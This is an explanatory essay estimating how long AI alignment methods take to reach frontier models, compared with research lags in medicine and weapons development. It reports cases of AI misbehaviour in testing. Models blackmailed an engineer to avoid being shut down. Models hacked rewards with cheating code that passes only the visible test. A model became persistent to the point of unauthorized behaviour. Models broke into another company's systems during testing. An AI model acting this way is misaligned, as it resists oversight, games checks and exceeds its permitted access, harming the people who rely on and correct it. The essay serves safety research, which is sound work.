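# How far the research lags of medicine and defense apply to AI alignment

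## What the research lags of medicine and defense measure

A research lag is the time from a stated starting point, such as the first publication of an idea, to a stated end point, such as its routine use. Researchers have often measured lags of ten to thirty years in medicine and weapons development. People now cite these figures in arguments about alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend and checking whether they do. Much of that work can take effect only through a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

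Suppose a funder is considering a project to develop a new test for whether a model conceals what it is doing, and has read that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. If the same lag applied, the results of a project that began in 2026 would reach practice in 2043. This estimate uses medicine as a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new one. Medicine may or may not resemble AI closely enough for that, but the funder first needs to know which events mark the start and end of the 17 years, and these differ across the literature.

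### The 17-year figure

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for every study that had quantified delays in health research. They found 23 papers, few of them comparable. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from publication to a clinical guideline, and others from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval as a drug.

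Three of the studies nonetheless arrived at 17 years, although each measured a different span. Balas and Boren (2000) added up figures from separate studies, each covering one stage between original research and use in practice. One stage took anywhere from 6 to 13 years, so the total ranges from 17 to 23. Grant and colleagues (2003) took five advances in the care of newborns and traced citations back through four generations of papers. Seventeen years was the typical span, found for three of the advances, while artificial surfactant took 13 years and intravenous feeding 21. Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry gives 17 years as the upper limit for the time between discovering a drug and selling it.

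Of the 23 studies, only the sum by Balas and Boren ended at actual use in practice. Most of the others ended at something easier to date, such as a publication, a guideline or a marketing approval. These are uncertain stand-ins for use, because doctors may take years to follow a guideline or may start a treatment long before a guideline exists. For example, they gave the drug lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

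Morris and colleagues asked whether the agreement on 17 years was a coincidence. One possible explanation they give is that citation indexes, records and memories are all less complete for older events, so the longest lags go unmeasured and the averages all fall below the same limit. If that is right, the agreement reflects the limits of the evidence more than the actual lags in medicine. Individual lags also vary widely. In one study of famous treatments, the middle half of the cases took between 0 and 221 years to get from first description to first specific use.

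The choice of lag matters to a funder because it changes the estimated return on research. For British cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005, economists estimated the return from better health at 9 percent a year, assuming a lag of 17 years. Assuming a lag of 10 years raises the estimate to 13 percent, and assuming 25 years lowers it to 6 percent.

### Where the years go in medicine

Breakdowns of single cases are more useful for adjusting a lag. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) followed seven topics in heart disease and mental health from discovery to use in Britain. They started the count when somebody had defined a clear intervention and selected it for testing, which for a drug is usually the day chemists first synthesize it with the disease in mind. They ended it when a concerted national roll-out began.

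The table gives the years for six of their timelines. Phase I drug trials check safety in a small group, phase II trials look for an effect, and phase III trials compare the drug with an alternative in many patients. The researchers matched other kinds of study to these phases where they could.

| Case | Discovery to first human research | Phase I to phase II | Phase II to phase III | Phase III or human research to first review | Review to first policy statement | Policy statement to roll-out | Total |
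|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Smoking bans, from first evidence on passive smoking | 14 | – | – | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | – | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
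| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | – | – | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

Amlodipine went from discovery to phase III trials in six years, with a company driving its development. The first research review came ten years later, and the first policy statement seven years after that. Part of that last delay was specific to Britain, whose guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, did not exist until 1999. Hanney and colleagues think some findings would have reached policy sooner if it had been founded earlier. Even after those 23 years, the guidelines listed amlodipine as a third-line treatment, and it became a first-line one only after further research.

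In the talking therapy's timeline, 15 years passed before human research on depression began, a delay that the researchers count as undesirable. Another ten years separated the policy statement from the roll-out, partly because the health service had too few trained therapists. With smoking bans, almost half of the 39 years fell between the first review of the evidence and a policy. The slow stage therefore differs from case to case, and a fix that would take years off one timeline might not shorten another.

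These totals are longer than 17 years mainly because the table follows one intervention from its beginning, whereas some of the older studies averaged over all the research papers that a clinical guideline cited, including recent ones. The total for a single case depends just as much on where the count starts and stops. Olanzapine took 20 years from discovery, but 28 if the count includes earlier research. Britain banned tobacco advertising on television 26 years after smoking was first linked to ill health, and took 54 years to ban it widely.

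Some of this time is spent on necessary testing. Aneurysm screening leads surgeons to operate on some men whose aneurysms would never have burst. Only a large trial could establish whether screening did more good than harm, and the 14 years in the table include that work. But how much testing to require is partly a choice. American regulators let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without completing large human trials, and these drugs had the shortest phase III and overall development times. Emergencies can shorten the stages even further, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, but they are poor guides to an ordinary lag.

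The researchers studied only seven subjects and estimated some of the dates, and they warn against generalizing. The part of their work that applies best to AI alignment is the method of dividing the lag into pieces and dating each one.

### Weapons

The classic study of lags in defense is Project Hindsight, which the US Department of Defense ran in the 1960s to learn what its research spending had produced. Teams of scientists and engineers analyzed 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each one, they listed the technology that the preceding model had lacked and traced it back to "events", which they defined as new ideas together with the work that first showed them to be feasible. They documented 710 events.

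*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, found that basic research aimed at an assigned problem entered the development of a weapon about nine years after somebody conceived the idea. Some of the research that scientists did simply to extend knowledge took 20 years or more to enter development. In an earlier account of the project, *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared the new weapons with similar ones in use 10 to 20 years before. Only 10 percent of the innovations in the new weapons had existed when engineers designed the old ones. They added that even highly applied research often needed 5 to 10 years before it fitted into a larger system.

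Most alignment projects respond to a known problem, so the nine-year lag is probably a closer match for them than the 20-year one. But the study's design favored short lags. The teams searched for what was new since the last model and looked mostly at work done after 1945, so they could have found few ideas that had gone unused for 30 years. Morris and colleagues suspected a similar ceiling on the lags measured in medicine.

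The current figures on weapons count from a much later point in the process, the start of a weapon program. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports each year on the Pentagon's most expensive purchases. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programs and tracks when they reach "initial operational capability". This usually means that some units, though not necessarily the whole force, have received the weapon in a minimal but usable form and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. For another 17 that had not, the expected time was 149 months, a little over 12 years.

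Project Hindsight measured the time from an idea to a weapon's development, and GAO measures the time from the start of a program to the first equipped units. The first measure ends roughly where the second begins. Adding nine years to eleven to get a 20-year lag for defense would repeat what Balas and Boren did in medicine, and it would combine data from periods half a century apart. Programs in the earlier period could be much quicker. For example, the C-141A transport aircraft went from contract in April 1961 to first service in October 1964.

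The sum would also count some years twice, because much of the research took place during development. About 41 percent of the research events for the Lance battlefield missile came after its development had started, as did 60 percent of those for the Minuteman II intercontinental missile. Planners on at least three projects, including Lance, had been assured that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates of the events show that it was not.

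The Pentagon still starts some programs before their technology is mature. Between 2018 and 2025, according to GAO, 18 of 40 programs on an acquisition route meant to take no more than five years began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which entered the same route with mature technology, moved to full-rate production within five years. Much of the difference between quick and slow programs may therefore come from how much research remained when the count of years began.

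### The cases that never arrive

Average lags include only research that reached its end point. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) cites a finding by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues that only 25 percent of prominent basic research with clear promise for treatment or prevention had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. For the discoveries that did lead to a highly cited study in humans, the median time to the first such study was 24 years.

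The defense figures have the same gap. The GAO averages leave out 15 of the 75 programs, which have reported no date for a first capability or keep it classified. Some programs end without delivering anything. Late in 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling a control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. A funder needs to know both the chance that a project succeeds and how long it takes if it does, but the historical lags measure only the time.

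### Five stages

Lag figures that start and stop at different points are easier to compare if every lag is divided into the same five stages: forming the idea, making it work, testing it, deciding to adopt it, and spreading its use. In alignment research, a frontier lab usually decides whether to adopt a method. Here, a method counts as adopted once it becomes part of how a lab trains, tests or approves a model it releases.

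The medical ranges below come from the six timelines in the earlier table. The range for testing combines the three columns from phase I to the first review, so it also includes the time taken to publish the trials and pool their results.

| Stage | Medicine (Hanney and colleagues) | Project Hindsight | Major weapons (GAO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Mostly before the count starts | Included from conception | Before the count starts |
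| Working method | 0 to 17 years | Included until the idea enters a weapon's development; about 9 years together with the idea stage, for directed basic research | Ideally complete at the start, often unfinished |
| Testing | 5 to 23 years | Feasibility only | Inside the 11 to 12 years |
| Decision to adopt | 0 to 19 years | Not timed | Largely made at the start, with later decisions on production |
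| Spread | 0 to 10 years, up to the start of a national roll-out | Not timed | First units only |

The fit is loose in places, especially for smoking bans, which nobody tests the way they test drugs, but the table shows a difference between the two fields that the totals don't. In medicine, the decision to adopt a treatment normally follows testing, whereas the military commits to a weapon when it starts a program, before much of the development and testing. Medical lags therefore include years of persuading people to adopt a finished treatment. The GAO figure includes little of that time, and would be longer if it counted ideas for which no program started.

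Once the stages are separated, the funder can also leave out those a project has already passed. A proposal to test a method that already works is comparable to a drug entering human trials. Of amlodipine's 23 years, 20 came after that point, as did 16 of olanzapine's 20 and 34 of the depression therapy's 49. None of these figures is yet a forecast for AI, but each is a better starting point than 17 years counted from an unknown event.

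Stages can overlap, so adding up their full lengths can overstate the total time. Researchers began an early study of aneurysm screening in 1984 and reported on it in 1991, but the first randomized trial had already started in 1989. Hanney and colleagues ended each stage when the next one began, so they counted five years for the early study instead of seven. Counted this way, the stages add up to the years that passed. Shortening a stage that overlaps with the next may not save any time overall. If the early study had appeared two years sooner, screening would probably have reached patients no earlier, because the trial had started without waiting for its results.

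Stages can also happen in a different order. British policy backed early treatment services for schizophrenia before anyone had published a review of the research, and the whole process took 18 years, the shortest total that Hanney and colleagues report. Alignment research still has few dates of its own. The main question about each of its stages is what has to be finished before the next can start, because faster work shortens the lag only where that work is holding up the next stage.

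## Measuring the lag of alignment research so far

Some alignment methods are now used in released models, and the dates of both are public. A funder can therefore check how long the methods took to reach those models before adjusting a lag estimate from medicine or defense. The record is short, but it comes from the labs that would have to adopt any new work.

The table below shows the time from a method's first public description, usually in a paper, to its adoption by a lab. It uses the release date of the first frontier model involved as the adoption date. If no lab appears to have adopted the method, the count runs to December 5, 2026, and the figure is a minimum.

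| Method | First public description | First released frontier model known to use it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Shaping values during pretraining | February 2023 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 20, 2024 | o1, December 5, 2024 | Minus 15 days |
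| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months or less |
| Mathematical theory of agents | December 2014 | None known | More than 11 years |
| Debate | May 2018 | None known | More than 8 years |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | December 2021 | None known | More than 4 years 11 months |

These lags look short beside the medical ones partly because the count starts later and stops earlier. Hanney and colleagues counted from when somebody had chosen a treatment to test until a national roll-out. The count here starts when a method is published, which may be long after an AI lab began working on it, and stops at one model from one company.

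### Methods that labs have adopted

The oldest adopted method is learning from human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behavior and asked which they preferred. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, and the agent learned by trial and error to earn high scores from that model. Their agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots.

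Applying the method to a commercial language model took several more years. On January 27, 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. OpenAI called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. The models were trained on sample answers that people had written and on their rankings of model outputs. These people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

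Other dates for the same method are also defensible. OpenAI had deployed an earlier version of InstructGPT in January 2021, which would cut a year off the lag. But according to a footnote to the 2022 announcement, the deployed models used a "slightly different" training method. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that method was not technically reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the 2017 approach. A comment under the post cites OpenAI's explanation that it had trained the model on human-written answers and on outputs that people gave the top rating. OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003, which it released in November 2022, the same month as ChatGPT. Counting to that month makes the lag 5 years 5 months.

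The start date is just as debatable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, traces the idea to a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions, and dates its first use on language models to 2019. The lag to January 2022 is about 13 years if counted from 2008 and two to three years if counted from 2019. The table uses 2017 because that year's paper combined a model of human preferences with reinforcement learning, the combination OpenAI later described for InstructGPT.

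Constitutional AI reached a product much faster. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in December 2022. It replaces some human judgments with AI judgments based on a written list of principles. The model criticizes and revises its own answers using the principles, and an AI model then picks which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic released Claude three months later. It had developed both the method and the model, so it had probably begun using the method before publishing the paper.

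OpenAI used deliberative alignment before publishing it. The method teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI published the method on December 20, 2024, two weeks after it began selling o1, a model trained this way.

Most alignment methods belong to post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. In February 2023, Korbak and colleagues proposed starting during pretraining, while the model is still learning to predict text. They marked passages as good or bad, so that a developer could later ask the model for the good kind. Anthropic now uses a related approach and trains Claude on large numbers of AI-written documents about how Claude should behave, along with AI-written stories about AIs that behave well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported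 that Anthropic had applied this and other techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) dates to November 2025.

It is debatable whether this is the same method. In the published experiments, Anthropic trained the model on the documents after ordinary pretraining and before teaching it to chat. If we defined the method strictly, as part of pretraining, this case would move to the unadopted group, with a lag of more than 3 years 9 months.

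### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the newest method in the table. Training data often contains examples of behavior that a developer doesn't want, such as reward hacking (passing a task's checks without doing the task). The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. A model that would already cheat when asked to has less to learn from examples of cheating, so the training puts less pressure on it to cheat in general.

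In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a small model on programming answers that cheated. One task asked for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number. The only visible test used the number 10, and the training answer returned 2 for every input. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts.

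The method also worked in three other settings, involving a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in math, and abusive replies on a discussion forum. But it could be sensitive to wording. In the math setting, Wichers and colleagues got much worse results when the instruction was to "respond" as if the user's answer was right than when it was to "behave" that way.

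Tan and colleagues (2025) independently studied the same technique in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Both groups had tested it only on models trained to imitate fixed examples, so neither had shown that it would work in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things out and can discover new ways to cheat.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for that model states that the company had used inoculation prompting in its highest-risk reinforcement learning settings. The report doesn't say when Anthropic began doing so, so the lag was at most four months. Despite far more reinforcement learning, Opus 4.6 did not hack rewards significantly more than earlier models, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behavior on tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic had taken several measures against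 reward hacking at once, so this result can't show how much inoculation prompting contributed.

Researchers were still finding weaknesses in the method months after its adoption. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested an improved version that also trains the model on clean examples. When they typed the training instruction into the finished models, 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned in the comparisons that could show an effect. Replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type lowered the rate to 8 percent or less, but this variant failed against flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes concluded that it hides the bad behavior rather than deleting it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that other common interventions can also leave misaligned behavior in place until something in the context triggers it.

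### Methods with no known adoption

No frontier lab appears to have announced that it trained, tested or approved a released model with any of the last three methods in the table, but a lab could be using one privately. Anthropic, for example, published its account of training on documents more than five months after releasing the first model that benefited from this training. A table compiled in early 2026 might therefore have listed that method as unadopted.

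Debate is the easiest of the three to imagine in use. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still tell which side had argued better, because each system would expose the other's mistakes.

Eliciting latent knowledge is more a problem than a finished method. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set it out in December 2021. The problem is to train a model to report what it knows when human overseers can't check the truth. For example, a model may have worked out that a burglar tampered with a security camera, even though the picture on the screen looks normal. Labs study the internal workings of models as part of their safety assessments, and the risk report for Opus 4.6 has a section on such work. But this work is only a partial tool,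 so it shouldn't count as adoption of a solution to the whole problem.

The mathematical theory of agents is even further from anything a lab could add to a training run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, set out its research agenda in December 2014. Its questions include how an agent should reason about a world that contains it and how to design an agent that won't resist correction. Results from this research might influence a later method without being named in it, which would make any adoption hard to date. Some of the basic research in Project Hindsight took 20 years or more to enter a weapon's development, so 12 years without adoption doesn't show that the theory has failed.

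### How Anthropic reduced blackmail in its tests

A lab can adopt a method that only partly works, as heart doctors did with lidocaine. The dates of adoption and success can be far apart, as they were in Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests.

The problem became public in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that, in a fictional test scenario, the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. The following month, Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

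In the test described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. From the emails, it could learn that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers closed off the honest ways to prevent the replacement. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

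Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, they saw no such behavior. They knew of no case outside a test.

The test itself quickly entered routine use. By August 2025, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which describes the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.1, had a section on agentic misalignment, the company's name for this kind of behavior.

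Reducing the behavior required explaining it. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded such behavior by accident, other training might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training at the time of Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about AIs that misbehave. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

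The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training. The rates are averages over three tests, which gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Extra training data | Amount | Rate of misaligned behavior |
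|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Good advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 3 million tokens | About 1% |

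Examples of good behavior alone made little difference. Examples that included the reasons helped much more, even though the AI made the same choice in both sets. The advice data, in which the user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

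Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the tests of Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025 and had a blackmail rate near zero. By the measure of adoption or of the original test, Anthropic had dealt with the problem in about four months.

The improvement didn't carry over well to situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training, where it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Training on a test can also make the test less useful, because the score can improve while problems elsewhere remain. Kutasov and colleagues therefore preferred training data that looked nothing like the test, so that a better score would be evidence of a broader change.

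Besides the advice data, the researchers tried the documents and stories described earlier. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chats. In an experiment on a small model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

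Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, six months after Anthropic first reported the blackmail behavior, was the first production model to use these broader techniques. It scored zero on the blackmail tests without any training on similar scenarios. However, Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behavior in untested situations, and they don't claim that their techniques would stop a model from learning to hack rewards. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the blackmail test, so for most of their experiments the researchers used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the study.

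### Reading the table

A lag of zero or less means that a lab finished the work and used it before telling anyone else. It doesn't include the time the research took. OpenAI researchers must have developed deliberative alignment well before o1's release, but their starting date isn't public. The advice data would have a negative lag too, of more than five months, if it had its own row in the table. It therefore makes sense to count from the start of the work for a project inside a lab. The lags in the table are more relevant to a project outside, because a lab often can't learn of a method until it is published, but the funder has to add the time it takes to produce the result.

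Leaving out the methods that haven't been adopted would discard evidence that adoption can take a long time. Their lags are unknown, but each is at least as long as the time that has passed so far. Statisticians call such cases censored. An average can't include them, because calculating one requires an exact figure for each case, but a median often can, because it depends only on the middle of the ranking and the censored cases are known to belong near the top.

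From shortest to longest, the lags of the five adopted methods were minus 15 days, 3 months, 4 months, 2 years 9 months, and 4 years 7 months, with a median of 4 months. The other three methods have all gone unadopted for more than 4 years 7 months, so they have the three longest lags of the eight. The median for all eight is halfway between the fourth and fifth lags, at 3 years 8 months, which is 11 times the median for the adopted methods alone.

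Some of the definitions discussed earlier would change the result:

| Cases and definitions | Median lag |
|---|---|
| Adopted methods only | 4 months |
| All eight methods | 3 years 8 months |
| All eight, with learning from human preferences counted from its first use on language models in 2019 | About 2½ years |
| All eight, with learning from human preferences counted as adopted only in November 2022 | About 4 years |
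| All eight, with shaping values during pretraining counted as unadopted | More than 4 years |

Secret adoption would matter less. If a lab had secretly begun using debate in 2024, the lag would be about six years, which is still in the upper half of the ranking, so the median would stay at 3 years 8 months. Only latent knowledge could plausibly change the median. If a lab had adopted a solution to that problem in 2025, the median would fall to about three years.

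The small number of cases is a more serious problem. If the eight methods were a random sample of alignment research, we could be about 93 percent confident that the true median lies between the second-shortest lag and the second-longest. That range runs from 3 months to more than 8 years. The sample also isn't random, since these are eight of the field's best-known ideas. Many papers propose methods that nobody tries again, and including them would probably push the median up. A fairer study would list every method proposed in one year, say 2022, and follow them all.

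The table is biased toward short lags for recent methods, because a method from 2025 could appear among the adopted ones only if it was adopted quickly. One that will take five years is still unadopted and probably not yet famous enough to list. Project Hindsight had a similar bias. The drop in lag from more than four years for the 2017 method to a few months for the 2025 one therefore may not mean that adoption is getting faster.

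The treatments that Hanney and colleagues followed had all been rolled out, after 18 to 49 years, so they correspond to the five adopted alignment methods, whose longest lag is under five years. The gap is large even after allowing for the different start and end points. The lags of these five methods are also shorter than the nine-year and eleven-year lags in defense. The closest medical match for all eight methods is the finding that only a quarter of promising basic discoveries had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Five of the eight alignment methods reached a released model in under five years, but that share is weak evidence about a typical project, because the methods were selected partly for their fame.

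Even a few cases show that the 17-year figure from medicine is not a minimum for alignment, because labs have adopted some methods within months of publication, mostly ones they had developed themselves. Other well-known proposals have gone five to twelve years without any known adoption. To estimate the lag for the test of whether a model conceals what it is doing, the funder would do better to look for the most similar cases than to use either median. One is the blackmail test, which Anthropic was using in a model's release assessment by the time the public heard of it. Eliciting latent knowledge is another, if the new test depends on finding information that a model has but doesn't report.

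## Adjusting for adoption by a few companies

A few companies decide whether most alignment methods reach a frontier model, which helps explain why some methods reached a released model within months while others have gone unused for years. A funder who starts from a medical or defense lag has to subtract the time spent on approvals that a lab can skip, then allow for obstacles that arise because so few companies can adopt a method.

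### The stages that concentration shortens

A new drug needs the agreement of several groups, usually one after another. A regulator has to approve it for sale. Guideline writers compare it with existing treatments, and a health service or insurer decides whether to pay for it. Then many thousands of clinicians each choose whether to prescribe it. A talking therapy also needs trained therapists.

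A change to a lab's post-training reaches users in fewer steps. Researchers show that the change works on an internal model, and the people responsible for the next release agree to include it. The lab then trains, tests and releases the model. Everyone who uses that model gets the change without having to choose it or know about it.

Having only a few companies adopt a method hardly affects the early columns of the medical table, because somebody still has to develop and test the method. It replaces the steps in the last two columns, from the first research review to a policy statement and from there to a roll-out. The column before them, from phase III to the first review, is harder to classify. Part of that time went on trials, and a lab needs some equivalent. The rest went on publishing and pooling results so that scattered decision-makers could judge them, and a lab with its own data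 can mostly skip this.

The table below recalculates the six medical timelines, in years.

| Case | Recorded total | Without the last two stages | Also without the time from phase III or human research to first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine | 23 | 16 | 6 |
| Olanzapine | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| Smoking bans | 39 | 19 | 14 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 49 | 27 | 15 |
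| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 48 | 40 | 17 |

Removing the last two stages shortens the lag by 4 to 22 years, with a median of 7.5. The last column removes too much, because it also leaves out some of the trials, so a fair adjustment lies between the two.

These savings are rough for two other reasons. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug before any national policy recommends it, so patients were probably already taking the drug during some of the years removed from the drug timelines. On the other hand, the timelines leave out the time clinicians take to change their habits after a roll-out begins, a delay that a lab avoids because its users don't need to change theirs.

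### Refusal, cost and the other labs

A lab that turns down a method withholds it from all of its users, whereas a doctor who ignores a guideline affects only their own patients. A researcher whom every frontier lab has turned down also has almost nowhere else to go. Having so few adopters therefore makes the lag less predictable as well as shorter, and the wide spread of lags among the eight alignment methods is consistent with this. A funder would do better to account for possible refusal by lowering the estimated chance of success than by adding a fixed number of years to the lag.

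A company may refuse a method because it needs more computing power or staff time, or because it makes the model less useful. OpenAI faced this kind of conflict in September 2026, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Training that made the model give up sooner might also have made it less useful.

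One lab's adoption of a method also doesn't oblige the others to adopt it. If each of three labs had a 50 percent chance of adopting a method each year, independently of the other two, the first adoption would take just over one year on average and the third just over three. The gap would be smaller if labs copied each other, and larger if one of them were especially reluctant.

The relevant lag depends on the harm. If a method stops a model from giving dangerous medical advice, it helps some users as soon as one lab adopts it. If it is meant to prevent any frontier model from escaping human control, the last lab to adopt it may matter most. The lags measured earlier all end when the first lab adopts a method, so they are too short for the second kind of problem.

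### Unpublished safety research

A lab can copy only the methods it knows about. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, gathers what current and former employees have disclosed about their companies' publication habits. It expresses confidence that frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

Accounts differ on how much of its safety research OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it did publish most of its research on extreme risks. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks, and Gao acknowledged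 that an average colleague might feel more pressure. At Anthropic, two researchers described a fairly free publication policy, under which teams still weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

The most specific evidence concerns Google DeepMind. Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company was particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini model look less capable or less safe than rival models.

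Six months is a small addition to a medical lag, but the delays can accumulate. If outside researchers need three results, each building on the last, and each comes out six months late, they lose a year and a half. It is unclear how many alignment papers count as "strategic". The embargo wouldn't stop Google DeepMind from using its own results immediately. It would also make the company look quicker in a table that measures the time from publication to adoption, because the count would start six months late.

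Some reasons for withholding research have nothing to do with competition. Writing a good paper takes time, and some findings would help people misuse a model. Papers about misbehaving AI may also end up in the training data of later models and teach them to misbehave, as science fiction may have done in the blackmail tests. More troubling, a lab might hide an effective method because it would be expensive to use and the lab doesn't want to be criticized for leaving it out. The post describes this incentive as plausible but doesn't document a case.

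The effect on other researchers is similar whatever the motive. Each lab needs its own team to rediscover what another already knows, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the labs are neglecting. Some knowledge does spread informally. One former OpenAI employee described breakthroughs passing by word of mouth, which helps labs near each other more than it helps researchers elsewhere.

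The labs also have a formal channel. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover alignment techniques. Drug companies keep early research secret too, but they must show a regulator their trial results before they can sell a drug.

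### Outside testers and embedded evaluators

Researchers outside the labs also need models to study. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers got only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, pointed out that the companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

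These limits could prevent some projects altogether. The funder's test for concealment might need thousands of runs on an unreleased model, or access to the model's unedited reasoning. A researcher without this access could work on older or openly available models, but a lab would then have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the test worked on frontier models.

More time with the finished model wouldn't solve the whole problem. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm while a company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outside testers can't see. Apollo gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This happened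 during safety testing, well before outsiders usually see a model.

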